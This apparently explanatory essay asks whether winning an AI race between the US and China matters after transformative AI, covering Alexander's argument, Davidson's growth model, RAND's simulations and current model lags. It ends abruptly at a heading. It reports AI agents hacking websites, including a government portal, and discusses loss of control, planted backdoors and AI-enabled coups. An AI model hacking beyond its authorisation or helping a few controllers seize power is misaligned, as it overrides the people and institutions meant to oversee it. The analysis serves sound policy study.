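# Whether winning an AI race still matters after transformative AI arrives

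## What would it mean to win an AI race, and why might it stop mattering?

An AI race is a competition between states, or between companies, to build more advanced artificial intelligence than their rivals and to build it sooner. The United States government has said it intends to win one. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) describes a race for "global dominance" in AI and says that victory would bring economic competitiveness, national security and "a new era of human flourishing". In September 2026, Donald Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). China's president, Xi Jinping, prefers to speak of a "symphony of international cooperation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026), but both governments expect AI to be a large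 source of future growth and power.

Much of the debate about the AI race concerns how to run it and how dangerous it would be. People ask less often what the winner would gain. If very powerful AI exists and does what its owners tell it to do, it may matter a great deal who had it first, or hardly at all.

### How far the technology might go

The answer depends partly on which kind of AI the race is for. Transformative AI changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, can do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do, such as accounting, drafting contracts and writing software. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in virtually every kind of cognitive work, as chess programs already do in chess.

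On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order that has federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The order takes its definition from the existing statute on AI, as shown in the full text published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. An American official who speaks of leading the world in superintelligence may therefore now mean only that the country leads in AI.

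An AI system's controller is the person, company or state whose instructions it follows. This is usually the builder. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) mentions an exception, in which an engineer or a hacker plants a backdoor in a very powerful system. That person would be the controller, even if the legal owner believed otherwise.

A lead is the time or capability by which one developer is ahead of the next. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated that the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, and that this gave it a lead of one or two years. Leads shrink through diffusion, the spread of a technology by trade, copying, theft or independent discovery. Alexander thought that most advances in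 training methods soon reached the other country in one of these ways.

A lead could also grow. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could do the same. A period in which AI speeds up its own improvement this way is called an intelligence explosion. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander imagined someone who goes to sleep with China six months ahead of the United States and wakes to find that China has fusion power, nanotechnology and starships.

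Such a jump might give its owner what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough technological and other superiority for complete world domination. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, compared a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The jump would also create a surplus, the output and resources that advanced AI adds to what exists today. The largest surplus Alexander imagines includes enough star systems for everyone.

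### Four things people call winning

Talk of "winning" covers at least four different achievements, and evidence about one of them often gets used to support a claim about another.

Winning an AI race can mean building the system before anyone else does. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, had this in mind when he said that "the risk of not being first is high". *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (STL.News, 2026) reports that Trump had just put him in charge of the new force.

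Staying ahead is harder because it has no end date. In an announcement reproduced in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Trump gave the new force the job of ensuring that America "continues to lead". His preamble to the 2025 plan, quoted in the Harvard Kennedy School's analysis, set the aim of achieving and maintaining "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, questions the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, a winner and a loser. It is also unclear what a country must be ahead in. Alexander separates computing power, models and applications, and can imagine an America whose slightly better models mostly answer users' questions while China's slightly worse ones optimise factories and pilot drones.

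Gaining power over rivals means being able to make them do things or stop doing them. The plan includes a mild version of this in a prediction, quoted by Asia Times, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. In the strong version, a state gains a decisive strategic advantage and could shut down every other AI programme by force or threat.

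Getting the future one wants is presumably the purpose of the other three, but advocates of racing seldom describe that future. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, challenges them to state plainly what success looks like, and what good it does to reach AGI a year or two before China and then stand by while China catches up.

Achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. The United States built the atomic bomb first, in 1945, but did not use its lead to prevent a Soviet bomb, which followed in 1949. A country might also gain power over all its rivals while most of its citizens lose. Amadori and colleagues raise the possibility of "snap coups", in which the few people who control a superintelligence turn it on their own government, and no election or court can restrain them afterwards. Alexander thinks people could get a future they would be glad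 of even if someone else had won in every other sense.

A human party can win an AI race only if the systems obey their controllers; building them first is not enough. There are reasons to doubt that they will obey. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and that other laboratories then reported similar incidents. Those agents were nowhere near superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of systems a thousand times more capable than people in every field. The chance that control fails is a risk of racing and is separate from the value of winning, which can be estimated only for cases in which control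 holds.

### Alexander's argument that the race matters less than people think

Alexander wrote *Most Technologies Aren't Races* while Joe Biden was president and before GPT-5 existed. He was answering people who oppose any delay to AI because China might win. He replies with a dilemma about how large a change AI will bring, and adds an argument for the lucky case.

AI may turn out to be only as important as electricity, cars or computers, which Alexander calls "normal" transformative technologies, a lower bar than the industrial revolution. Each of those technologies left the balance of power roughly where it was, and every developed country ended up with it. Thomas Edison may have won the electricity race, and he got rich, but his descendants do not rule the world and America gained no special advantage. Karl Benz and Henry Ford also got rich, but Toyota and Tesla now matter as much as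 their companies do. The winner of the computer race is hard to name, since the candidates range from Charles Babbage to Bill Gates, and chip manufacturing is now centred in Taiwan.

He allows for exceptions, nearly all of them military technologies in wartime. America's brief monopoly on nuclear weapons was enough to end the Second World War. He argues that this is because a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, with no slightly worse version in between. Stealth bombers vary in quality, so America's rivals had planes that were somewhat less stealthy. Outside the most extreme scenarios, he expects AI to be like the bombers, because a country two years behind would have a somewhat worse model and could steal the technology to catch up.

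So this part of the argument holds only if AI capability comes in degrees and followers catch up before the leader does something they cannot undo. Alexander concedes that even an ordinary lead might decide "a badly timed war". He also chose examples that favor his case. The industrial revolution would have been a harder example for him, because Britain had steam-powered gunboats in the Opium Wars and China did not, and China accepted terms that it took about a century to throw off. China eventually got steam engines too, but too late to avoid those terms.

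The other possibility is that AI advances in a sudden leap. Alexander thinks others borrowed the talk of an AI race from transhumanists, people who hope that technology will carry humanity past its present biological limits. He finds two reasons among them for caring who wins. The first is alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act in accordance with its operators' goals. If unaligned AI could destroy humanity, developers who know how to align it should reach the dangerous level before developers who do not care. Alexander accepts this, but he calls it academic as long as nobody knows how to align AI, and he would rather have everyone adopt the solution together. The second reason is the intelligence explosion. If AI crosses a threshold and then improves itself without limit, whoever crosses second really has lost.

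But a leap of that kind is also the case in which people are least likely to keep control of AI. Engineers would normally debug one version of a system and prepare for the next. In an overnight explosion, the system would rewrite itself many times before anyone woke up, and the next version they saw would be a million steps further on. Alexander therefore complains that his opponents are inconsistent. They dismiss alignment because they think AI is just another technology, yet they refuse to slow down for it because they think AI is so important that America must win. An ordinary technology would not make winning vital, and one important enough to do so would make alignment matter more than speed.

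This is a good reply to someone who holds both opinions, but it is weaker against someone who expects a fast leap and expects to keep control of it. Alexander says that everyone he knows who believes in fast takeoffs is a "doomer", but that is evidence only about people he knows. The step also requires a leap too fast for anyone to test anything along the way, and he argues for that only in the overnight case.

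In the last part of the essay, Alexander supposes that the leap happens and the AI remains aligned, and he doubts that today's political fears would still apply. Xi put Uighurs in camps, he says, because he was afraid of a revolt, and nobody can revolt against the controller of such a technology. Biden could not overregulate small businesses if there were none, and people who could change their bodies at will would have little to fear from the prejudices that might flourish under Mark Zuckerberg. Alexander expects "too much surplus for dividing-the-surplus problems to feel compelling anymore". Whoever was in charge could let everybody enjoy the results and enforce a few basic rules.

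He attaches the condition that the winner is not "actively a sadist", and admits that much depends on it. He later asks for somewhat more: enough decency not to ruin the future, and a willingness to take good advice from the AI. He thinks Xi, Biden and Zuckerberg all meet this standard. Some ideologues do not, but he thought they were far from the frontier of AI. He also expects disputes to remain over who may have children and how many, whether people may stimulate their own pleasure so thoroughly that they never want to stop, and who gets the star systems closest to Earth. He is content for the National People's Congress, the US constitution or Meta's corporate charter to settle them. He does not think the difference between these is worth any large reduction in humanity's chance of surviving.

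This argument needs stronger premises than its light tone suggests. The surplus has to be real and within reach. The winner has to share some of it, and even a winner who is not cruel might be too indifferent to bother, however little he would miss it. He must also want nothing that requires other people's obedience. Rulers have repressed people out of fear of revolt, but they have also persecuted them to make them believe the right things, and owning more star systems would not satisfy that wish. Finally, the winner's successors have to be decent too, for as long as the arrangement lasts.

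In a later essay, Alexander writes that advocates of AI safety "actually want to win the race with China", because anyone who appreciates what superintelligence could do is reluctant to let dictators have it. (He says in a note that he accepts the idea of a race only for the purposes of that essay.) This is in some tension with his earlier essay, but the two positions are compatible. In the earlier essay, he argues that who wins matters little compared with whether humanity survives, so he can still strongly prefer one winner when survival is not at stake.

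### Three doctrines about what first place brings

Amadori and colleagues sorted AI experts' public statements into three camps, which they call doctrines. They work at ControlAI and Conjecture and want international limits on AI development. Their paper only records opinions, so the number of famous names in a camp is not evidence that the camp is right.

People who hold the dominance doctrine expect the first actor to build superintelligence to gain lasting power over everyone else. They argue that once AI systems do most AI research, human researchers no longer limit the pace, and the side with the better systems improves them faster. A small gap then widens until nobody can close it. In their view, the leader uses its systems to develop drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. It can then disarm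 its opponents with little harm to itself, stop their AI programmes and keep its position for good. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that a temporary lead could become a durable one.

Those who hold the extinction doctrine agree about the speed and power of AI, but they expect humanity to lose control of it, leaving no winner. Under the replacement doctrine, AI will take over human tasks, perhaps nearly all of them, without overturning the way states and economies work. No government will obtain a weapon that beats all others, and countries will compete over AI for ordinary commercial and military reasons. People who hold this view can expect enormous economic change and still think a country can survive coming second. The camps overlap, and Amodei's writings can be quoted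 in support of more than one.

Alexander's argument applies differently to each camp. His examples of electricity and cars suit the replacement doctrine, and his warning about an overnight leap is close to the extinction doctrine. The dominance doctrine fits neither half of his dilemma well, because its holders have in mind a leap that takes months or a year or two. That might be too fast for rivals to catch up but slow enough for engineers to test one version before they build the next. If this middle case is realistic, a race could be both winnable and worth winning, and only Alexander's claim about surplus would remain. The dominance camp has an answer to that claim too. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that a state with a monopoly on powerful AI could use it for surveillance and build a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove. If nobody can ever catch up, nobody can correct a bad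 winner, so the outcome depends on whether the condition about decency holds.

Alexander thinks China is following something like the replacement doctrine. In the "fast follow" strategy he describes, China accepts models one or two years behind America's, keeps the gap from growing by smuggling chips and copying methods, and puts AI to use in factories, robots and weapons sooner than America does. His account comes mostly from personal conversations, so it is not firm evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. But the strategy makes sense only if being a year or two behind isn't decisive. Alexander points out that if American systems became superintelligent during that time, China's advantage in robots and drones would no longer look so impressive.

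## Would the first to build transformative AI stay ahead?

Whether China's fast-follow strategy can work depends largely on how economies grow once AI does most of the work.

### How a head start could grow

Economies today grow roughly exponentially, meaning output rises by about the same percentage every year. If American output is eight times British output and both grow at 2%, American output will still be eight times as large in a century. A head start under exponential growth lasts, but it doesn't get larger in relative terms.

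The researcher Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that AGI could change this. A country can already spend its output on more machines, but not on a larger population. If AI and robots could do both mental and physical work, a country could also spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output, and the growth rate itself would rise. Davidson calls this superexponential growth. He admits that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much, so many of them would reject his argument at this step.

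He illustrates it with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time in years and k is a constant. The equation describes an economy whose growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose k is 0.02 and two countries differ only in their starting outputs, which are 1 and 0.8. At first the larger country grows at 2% a year and the smaller at 1.6%, and the larger has 56% of their combined output. After 45 years their outputs are 10 and about 2.9, and the larger country's share is 78%. Four years later their outputs are 50 and about 3.7, and its share is 93%.

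The equation gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, so it must stop being true before then. The outcome depends on how fast growth becomes before physical limits slow it down. Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with the vast majority of the world economy. He finds it plausible that AI labour and physical infrastructure could both double in weeks at the limits of technology.

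In the same example, the lead measured in time stays constant, with the smaller country reaching every level of output exactly 12.5 years after the larger one. The smaller country's share collapses because the amount of growth that happens in 12.5 years keeps increasing. If both countries eventually reached the same limit on output, the smaller one would get there 12.5 years later and they would be equal again. So faster-than-exponential growth doesn't by itself make any country permanently dominant. Davidson accepts this, and suggests that a leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space while it is still ahead.

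### Trade and other people's machines

The two countries in the example don't interact, but real countries trade. Davidson points out that if growth depends on the size of the whole trading area, the bigger bloc grows faster. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If every country got the same AI at the same time and the countries producing the other three quarters traded among themselves, they would outgrow America. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country would therefore need to start with more than half of world output.

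Davidson thinks a leader in AI could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would put the United States at about 70%. (If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US share would rise from 25% to 73%.) China might also pass half if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-out. The United States and its allies are already above half, if they act together. The British example supports only part of this argument, because Britain gained ground quickly by industrialising early but lost most of it when other countries industrialised too.

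Another difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. Chipmakers everywhere depend on machines built by the Dutch company ASML, for instance, and if the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its economy was doubling every year, or even every week, it would soon recover. Threatening to stop trading might also win it a deal that let it keep pulling ahead. Or it could withdraw from trade gradually, which Davidson finds especially plausible.

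He assumes here that everyone loses the same share of their output. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two thirds of it, while the rest of the world lost only half of theirs, the two sides would end up with equal output. A country that relies on foreign machines to make its chips could easily be hurt more than the countries that make the machines.

### Copying and the German factory

Davidson takes diffusion more seriously than any other objection. Countries behind the frontier can copy what the leading country had to discover. Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States during long stretches of the twentieth century, largely by adopting existing technologies. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them. When OpenAI presented o1, it published a graph of how performance rose with the amount of computing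 the model used while answering, and Davidson thinks this made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also pay to use a model and train their own on its outputs, or buy a robot and take it apart.

A government could try to prevent all this, but it would have to forbid sales that its own companies want to make. That would make the country poorer in the short run but give it a larger share of world output later. Davidson doubts that the United States is currently coordinated enough to do it.

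He also thinks that the leader's companies would have very strong reasons to work abroad. An American AI company would have a great deal of cognitive labour to sell, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are in other countries. American AI systems might, for example, instruct German workers on how to use their existing machines to build robots, which would then build the next generation of robots in Germany. If there was only one American AI company, it could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains. If there were several, they would compete for the business, and the German manufacturers might keep most of the gains. Because the robots would be in Germany in both cases, Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if America has a big lead in AI.

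He can think of two circumstances in which a country might seriously try to stop diffusion. A small group could seize power with the help of obedient AI systems and then block whatever trade it liked. Or the United States and its allies could extend their export controls on AI chips until authoritarian countries had no access to AGI, and a bloc led by China could do the same to them. He considers an effort by America and its allies the most likely route, because it would be much harder to persuade Americans to make themselves poorer to leave other democracies behind.

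Finally, he considers whether such a bloc would set a dangerous precedent for its own members. Suppose a hundred people each control an equal part of the economy. Fifty-one of them could unite and outgrow the other forty-nine. Then twenty-six of the fifty-one could do the same to the remaining twenty-five, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group. Davidson replies that they might take the risk anyway, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make binding promises to each other. He puts more weight on two other replies. A bloc of democracies might trust that no smaller group within it would find an equally strong cause to unite around, and if the leader was a single country, its government could stop any part of it from breaking away.

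The reply about government is good as long as the government is in charge. It would be much weaker if a few owners of AI systems produced most of the country's output and the government depended on them. The democracies might lose their shared cause if the rivals who gave them a reason to unite disappeared.

Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He is unsure whether anyone would make that effort or how hard it would be. This is much weaker than the claim that whoever builds AGI first will stay ahead, because it makes the outcome depend on a policy that the leader's own businesses would have reason to fight.

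### Can people copy a superintelligence in time?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in a discussion of the post that Davidson had overrated diffusion. If China was progressing at a hundred times the normal rate, foreign engineers working at human speed would still need about as long as they do today to take a Chinese product apart, understand it and build their own, and by then it would be obsolete. He also expected fewer leaks, because once AI systems did the research, few humans would know the important secrets and human spies could not infiltrate the AI workforce. On this view, even a small country might outgrow the rest of the world, provided it had a sizeable head start in an intelligence explosion and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

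Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too. If AI makes designing something from scratch a hundred times faster, he argued, it should speed up copying at least as much, because the copier starts with more clues. It turned out that Kokotajlo had been picturing a country with superintelligence facing countries without it, while Davidson had been picturing a Germany that could rent American AI or use somewhat worse Chinese AI.

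They then disagreed about how much worse. Davidson allowed that in the kind of explosion *AI 2027* describes, a six-month lead might be worth roughly a thousand times as many researchers, each smarter and thinking four times as fast, so German engineers with six-month-old AI might well be too slow. But he expected the software explosion to end eventually, after which the followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If building a robot industry took many more years, the followers would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected AI and industry to grow at overlapping times, so that the leader would already own more than half of the useful factories and machines by the time anyone matched its software.

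Whether the leader stays ahead depends largely on how soon robots can build more robots. Software can improve overnight, but factories need electricity and metal, which has to be mined. The faster the physical economy can grow, the less time a follower has to catch up.

Kokotajlo made an earlier version of his argument in 2019, for people who expect AI to advance gradually. He assumed that AI would be like the industrial revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. He argued that a country thirty years ahead of everyone else during or after the industrial revolution could probably have conquered the world. At the faster pace, a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough. Technology companies often have leads of that length. Britain tried to keep its early industrial machines to itself, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the blueprints out. Kokotajlo thought a single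 AI project would leak much less than an entire economy.

He later withdrew a central part of this in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), writing, "My original argument was wrong". He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A project that keeps its discoveries secret may get more and more ideas ahead of its rivals without getting any further ahead in time. He compares the projects to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The two economies in Davidson's equation behave the same way, with a fixed gap of 12.5 years.

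The lead in time can also shrink. A project that is 300 ideas ahead has a three-year lead if its nearest rival finds 100 ideas a year. If general progress speeds up and the rival comes to find 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. The leader has to find new secrets faster to keep the same lead in time, but Kokotajlo supposes that it might get 90% of its new ideas from published research that the follower can read too. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead was in the twentieth century.

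The review still leaves room for a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo thinks that a corporation responsible for 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff would probably have enough to gain one. The correction also weakens his reply to Davidson less, because a leader whose own AI systems do nearly all of its research no longer depends on research done elsewhere. Its lead in time need not shrink, and each month of that lead becomes more valuable. The difficulty is reaching that point before rivals catch up, since developers currently learn a great deal from each other.

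### One company against everyone

Davidson considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company would be better coordinated than a country, and it could refuse sales that would help its rivals. To outgrow the world, it would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying up most of the world's AI chips. Lobbying for friendly regulation or sabotaging its competitors might also help. It would then have nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, but it would still have to acquire more factories and machines than everyone else combined before another company caught up.

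The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, so the company could not buy half of it. Davidson generously supposes that it starts with $1 trillion of this capital and has nine months left. If its machines could double in number every month, it would end up with $512 trillion. If they doubled once a year, which is his estimate for the period just after AGI, it would end up with about $1.7 trillion.

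He bet against the company for this reason. He later added that he should have counted from the end of the software explosion, when AI would be much more capable and machines might double faster. That made the idea more plausible to him, though after the exchange with Kokotajlo he still thought it unlikely. One of his doubts was that the leader would have to pay companies such as ASML for their help, and ASML could wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought that a superintelligence would find ways around this, for example by outbidding ASML for its own suppliers. The government would also have to choose not to intervene, and the company's growing industrial strength would give the government an obvious national security reason to do so.

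### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

Davidson and Kokotajlo argue mostly from examples. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built a mathematical model for RAND, an American research organisation, to find the conditions under which a lead shrinks or reinforces itself. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that keeps widening while the follower can do nothing to restore the balance in the time that matters. The gap may be small at first and widen slowly, and Sytsma says that even a large one doesn't necessarily let the leader force its rival to do anything.

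The model has a leader and a follower, each of which may be a country or a bloc, and it follows three gaps between them. The gap in technology, Δx, is a matter of how good each side's AI is. The gap in deployment, Δz, is a matter of how much of the economy uses it. The gap in hardware, Δh, covers chips, data centres and power. All of them are logarithms, so 0 means that the two sides are equal, 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. They change according to three equations:

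dΔx/dt = φ + λₓΔx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λ_zΔz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μΔy + λ_hΔh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, and they fade after a few months or years. Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. When λₓ is −0.14, followers copy and catch up quickly enough to halve the technology gap in about five years. When λₓ is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI further, and the gap widens.

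The remaining terms link the gaps to each other. β measures how much the leader learns from using its AI. Better AI also spreads further through the economy, at a rate that depends on ρ. But a country can't run more AI than its chips allow, so τ slows deployment when it gets ahead of hardware. The leader learns only from AI that is running. μ describes how far a gap in income, Δy, turns into a gap in hardware. The income gap depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. When investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, the income gap is the sum of Δx and Δz.

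A lead can reinforce itself in several ways. The most obvious is self-improving AI, and Sytsma counts every run with a positive λₓ as containing an intelligence explosion. There is also a "development flywheel", in which people use better AI more widely and the developer learns from that use to improve it further. The flywheel works even if technology leaks steadily to the follower, as long as β times ρ is larger than λₓ times λ_z. One of Sytsma's examples easily meets this condition: β and ρ are both 0.9 and both kinds of gap close at a rate of 0.2, so the products are 0.81 and 0.04. When chips are scarce, a slower process can take over, in which the richer side buys more hardware, uses more AI, learns more and becomes richer again. A chip shortage therefore holds the leader back at first but may later protect its lead.

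Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges. He ran the model 4,000 times, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and either fast or slow investment. After 20 years, depending on the head start and the speed of investment, the two sides had converged in about 20 to 24% of runs, and the leader was at least a hundred times richer than the follower in 39 to 62%. A longer head start made the hundredfold gap more common but hardly changed how often the two sides converged.

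The runs in between count as decisive advantages because the gap would keep growing in the model. But after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer, and most governments would not consider being that far behind a loss.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had self-improving AI (a positive λₓ). Another 80 reached it by reinvesting income in hardware, and two reached it through the flywheel alone. The runs with self-improving AI took about ten years on average, and the others tended to take longer.

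### What the simulated shares mean

These figures of 39 to 62% depend on how often Sytsma drew each value, so they are not the probability that the winner of an AI race becomes a hundred times richer than the loser. He drew λₓ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. About 62% of that range is positive, which means that about 62% of runs had self-reinforcing progress from the start. With the other ranges he chose, every such run has to diverge.

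The results depended heavily on whether λₓ was positive. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λₓ, and 1,942 of them (78%) reached a hundredfold gap. About 1,500 should have had a negative λₓ. Only 82 of those (between 5 and 6%) reached a hundredfold gap, and more than half converged. Someone who thought there was a one in five chance of self-reinforcing progress, and accepted everything else in the model, would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 20%, compared with the average of 51% across all of Sytsma's runs.

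Sytsma based the upper limit of 0.50 on an estimate that automated research could make software progress about four times as fast. He assumed that half of this progress matters for the quality of a country's technology and that a quarter of the speed-up remains with the leader after rivals have copied what they can. These assumptions give 0.53, which he rounded down. If only a twentieth of the speed-up stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.1. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about how much of it stays with the leader, so the model can't settle their dispute. Sytsma also seems to mix up two quantities. His formula gives the yearly increase in the technology gap, but λₓ multiplies the gap, and the two agree only when the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good as its rival's.

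The model also has no trade between the two sides, so nothing like Davidson's German factory can happen in it. Catching up gets no easier as the gap widens, although a country that is far behind usually has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that if it did get easier, some gaps that grow without limit in the model would settle at a very large but finite size. He also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that it stays under control. The model still shows that a lead can become self-reinforcing without an intelligence explosion, although in Sytsma's runs such a lead rarely grew to a hundredfold gap within 20 years.

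Sytsma then tested whether a follower could still limit the gap once the leader was five times richer. "Full-stack denial" represents trying to keep the leader from getting advanced chips or expanding its hardware. "Ecosystem containment" represents milder measures, such as technical standards and purchasing rules that keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

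| Runs and policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing AI, full-stack denial | 3.0 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Self-reinforcing AI, ecosystem containment | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| No self-reinforcing AI, full-stack denial | 30.1 | 67.5 | 92.8 |
| No self-reinforcing AI, ecosystem containment | 9.6 | 14.5 | 19.3 |

When strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years in runs with self-reinforcing AI and 6.9 years in runs without it. Strong denial worked better when the follower started earlier. In runs with self-reinforcing AI, it prevented the gap about a quarter of the time if the follower began well before the leader was five times richer.

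The high success rates come from only about eighty runs and may overstate the follower's chances. A country with a fifth of its rival's income would have to deprive that rival of chips and supplies. It could do this with a company like ASML on its side, but otherwise it is hard to see how. Still, the difference between the two kinds of run is large enough to matter for policy. A follower that expects ordinary technological progress has time to wait and see whether a gap opens, but if AI is improving itself, waiting until the gap is obvious is probably too late.

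### How far apart developers are now

Researchers have measured how far some followers lag behind the leaders today. Most of the recent figures compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, so the comparison also roughly indicates the gap between America and China.

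The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. That lag is slightly longer than in October 2025, and Epoch AI had earlier measured an average of three months. The gap on the index grew from about 7 points to 8, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

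The lag is longer for some skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyberattacks and similar tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. A 2026 joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart found that another open model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks. The most recent figure is from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which in October 2026 put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber skills. On a test of understanding IKEA furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind.

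These measurements count against the claim that the leaders have already pulled away for good. Copying, independent discovery or both have kept the followers within months of the frontier. Since 2025, the lag has grown by about a month on Epoch's general index but shrunk on AISI's cyber measure.

They are much less informative about what would happen after AGI. The comparison covers only released models, and a closed developer may be using a better one internally that outsiders can't test. Some followers may also look stronger than they are because they trained for well-known public tests. Even a perfect measurement would cover only the technology gap in Sytsma's model, not hardware, where Alexander thought America was far ahead, or how widely each country uses its AI, where China may be doing better.

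More importantly, a steady lag in months is compatible with both equal exponential growth and runaway growth. The smaller economy in Davidson's equation stays 12.5 years behind while its share of output falls from 44% to 7%. A follower that stays six months behind may therefore be in no trouble, or may be about to become irrelevant, and it can't tell which from the lag alone. It would learn more from whether AI is speeding up the leader's research, and whether the leader still sells access to its models and publishes its findings. Followers learn from both today, and a leader that wanted to stay ahead could withdraw them.

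## Could the leader use its advantage to control its rivals?

If the United States built AGI a year before China and kept it under control, China would know that AGI is possible and have a strong reason to hurry. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern Branwen asks what the United States would do with its one-year lead and suggests several answers.

### What a country could do with a year's lead

The leader could try sabotage. American AI systems might hack Chinese AI programmes as hard as they could without starting a nuclear war. They would have to find every serious project, do enough damage to stop it and attack again whenever the Chinese repaired it. China could disconnect its best computers from outside networks, move the work to secret sites or attack American data centres in return. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that few cyberattacks have had a large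 effect, even in wars involving states that are good at them. But AGI might be much better at hacking than humans are.

The leader could also use force. Gwern imagines the United Nations approving American air strikes on the Chinese mainland. But China could veto the approval and fire on the American aircraft carriers, and it has nuclear weapons.

A ban on rival AGIs would need a way to check that China had stopped, and a reason for China to agree. China could refuse, or agree and then cheat. It could also demand that the United States accept the same limits, which would take away much of the advantage the Americans had won.

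The leader could instead offer to share or license its AI if its rival stopped its own programme. China would have to trust the United States to keep providing access, and the United States would have to trust China not to take the technology and continue its programme anyway.

Doing nothing would be the easiest choice. America could enjoy a year of economic growth above 10% while it waited for the first Chinese AGIs. This might be enough if the economic lead compounded, but otherwise America would soon lose its advantage. Gwern suspects that governments would drift into an easy stopgap like this one, whatever advocates of racing intended.

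He doesn't accept the answer that the AGIs will think of something, because asking them won't help if they can only come up with plans the government has already refused to carry out. But this assumes people can already list all the plans worth considering. Someone who expects superintelligence may expect it to find others, such as a way to disarm China without killing anyone.

### The case that a lead brings control

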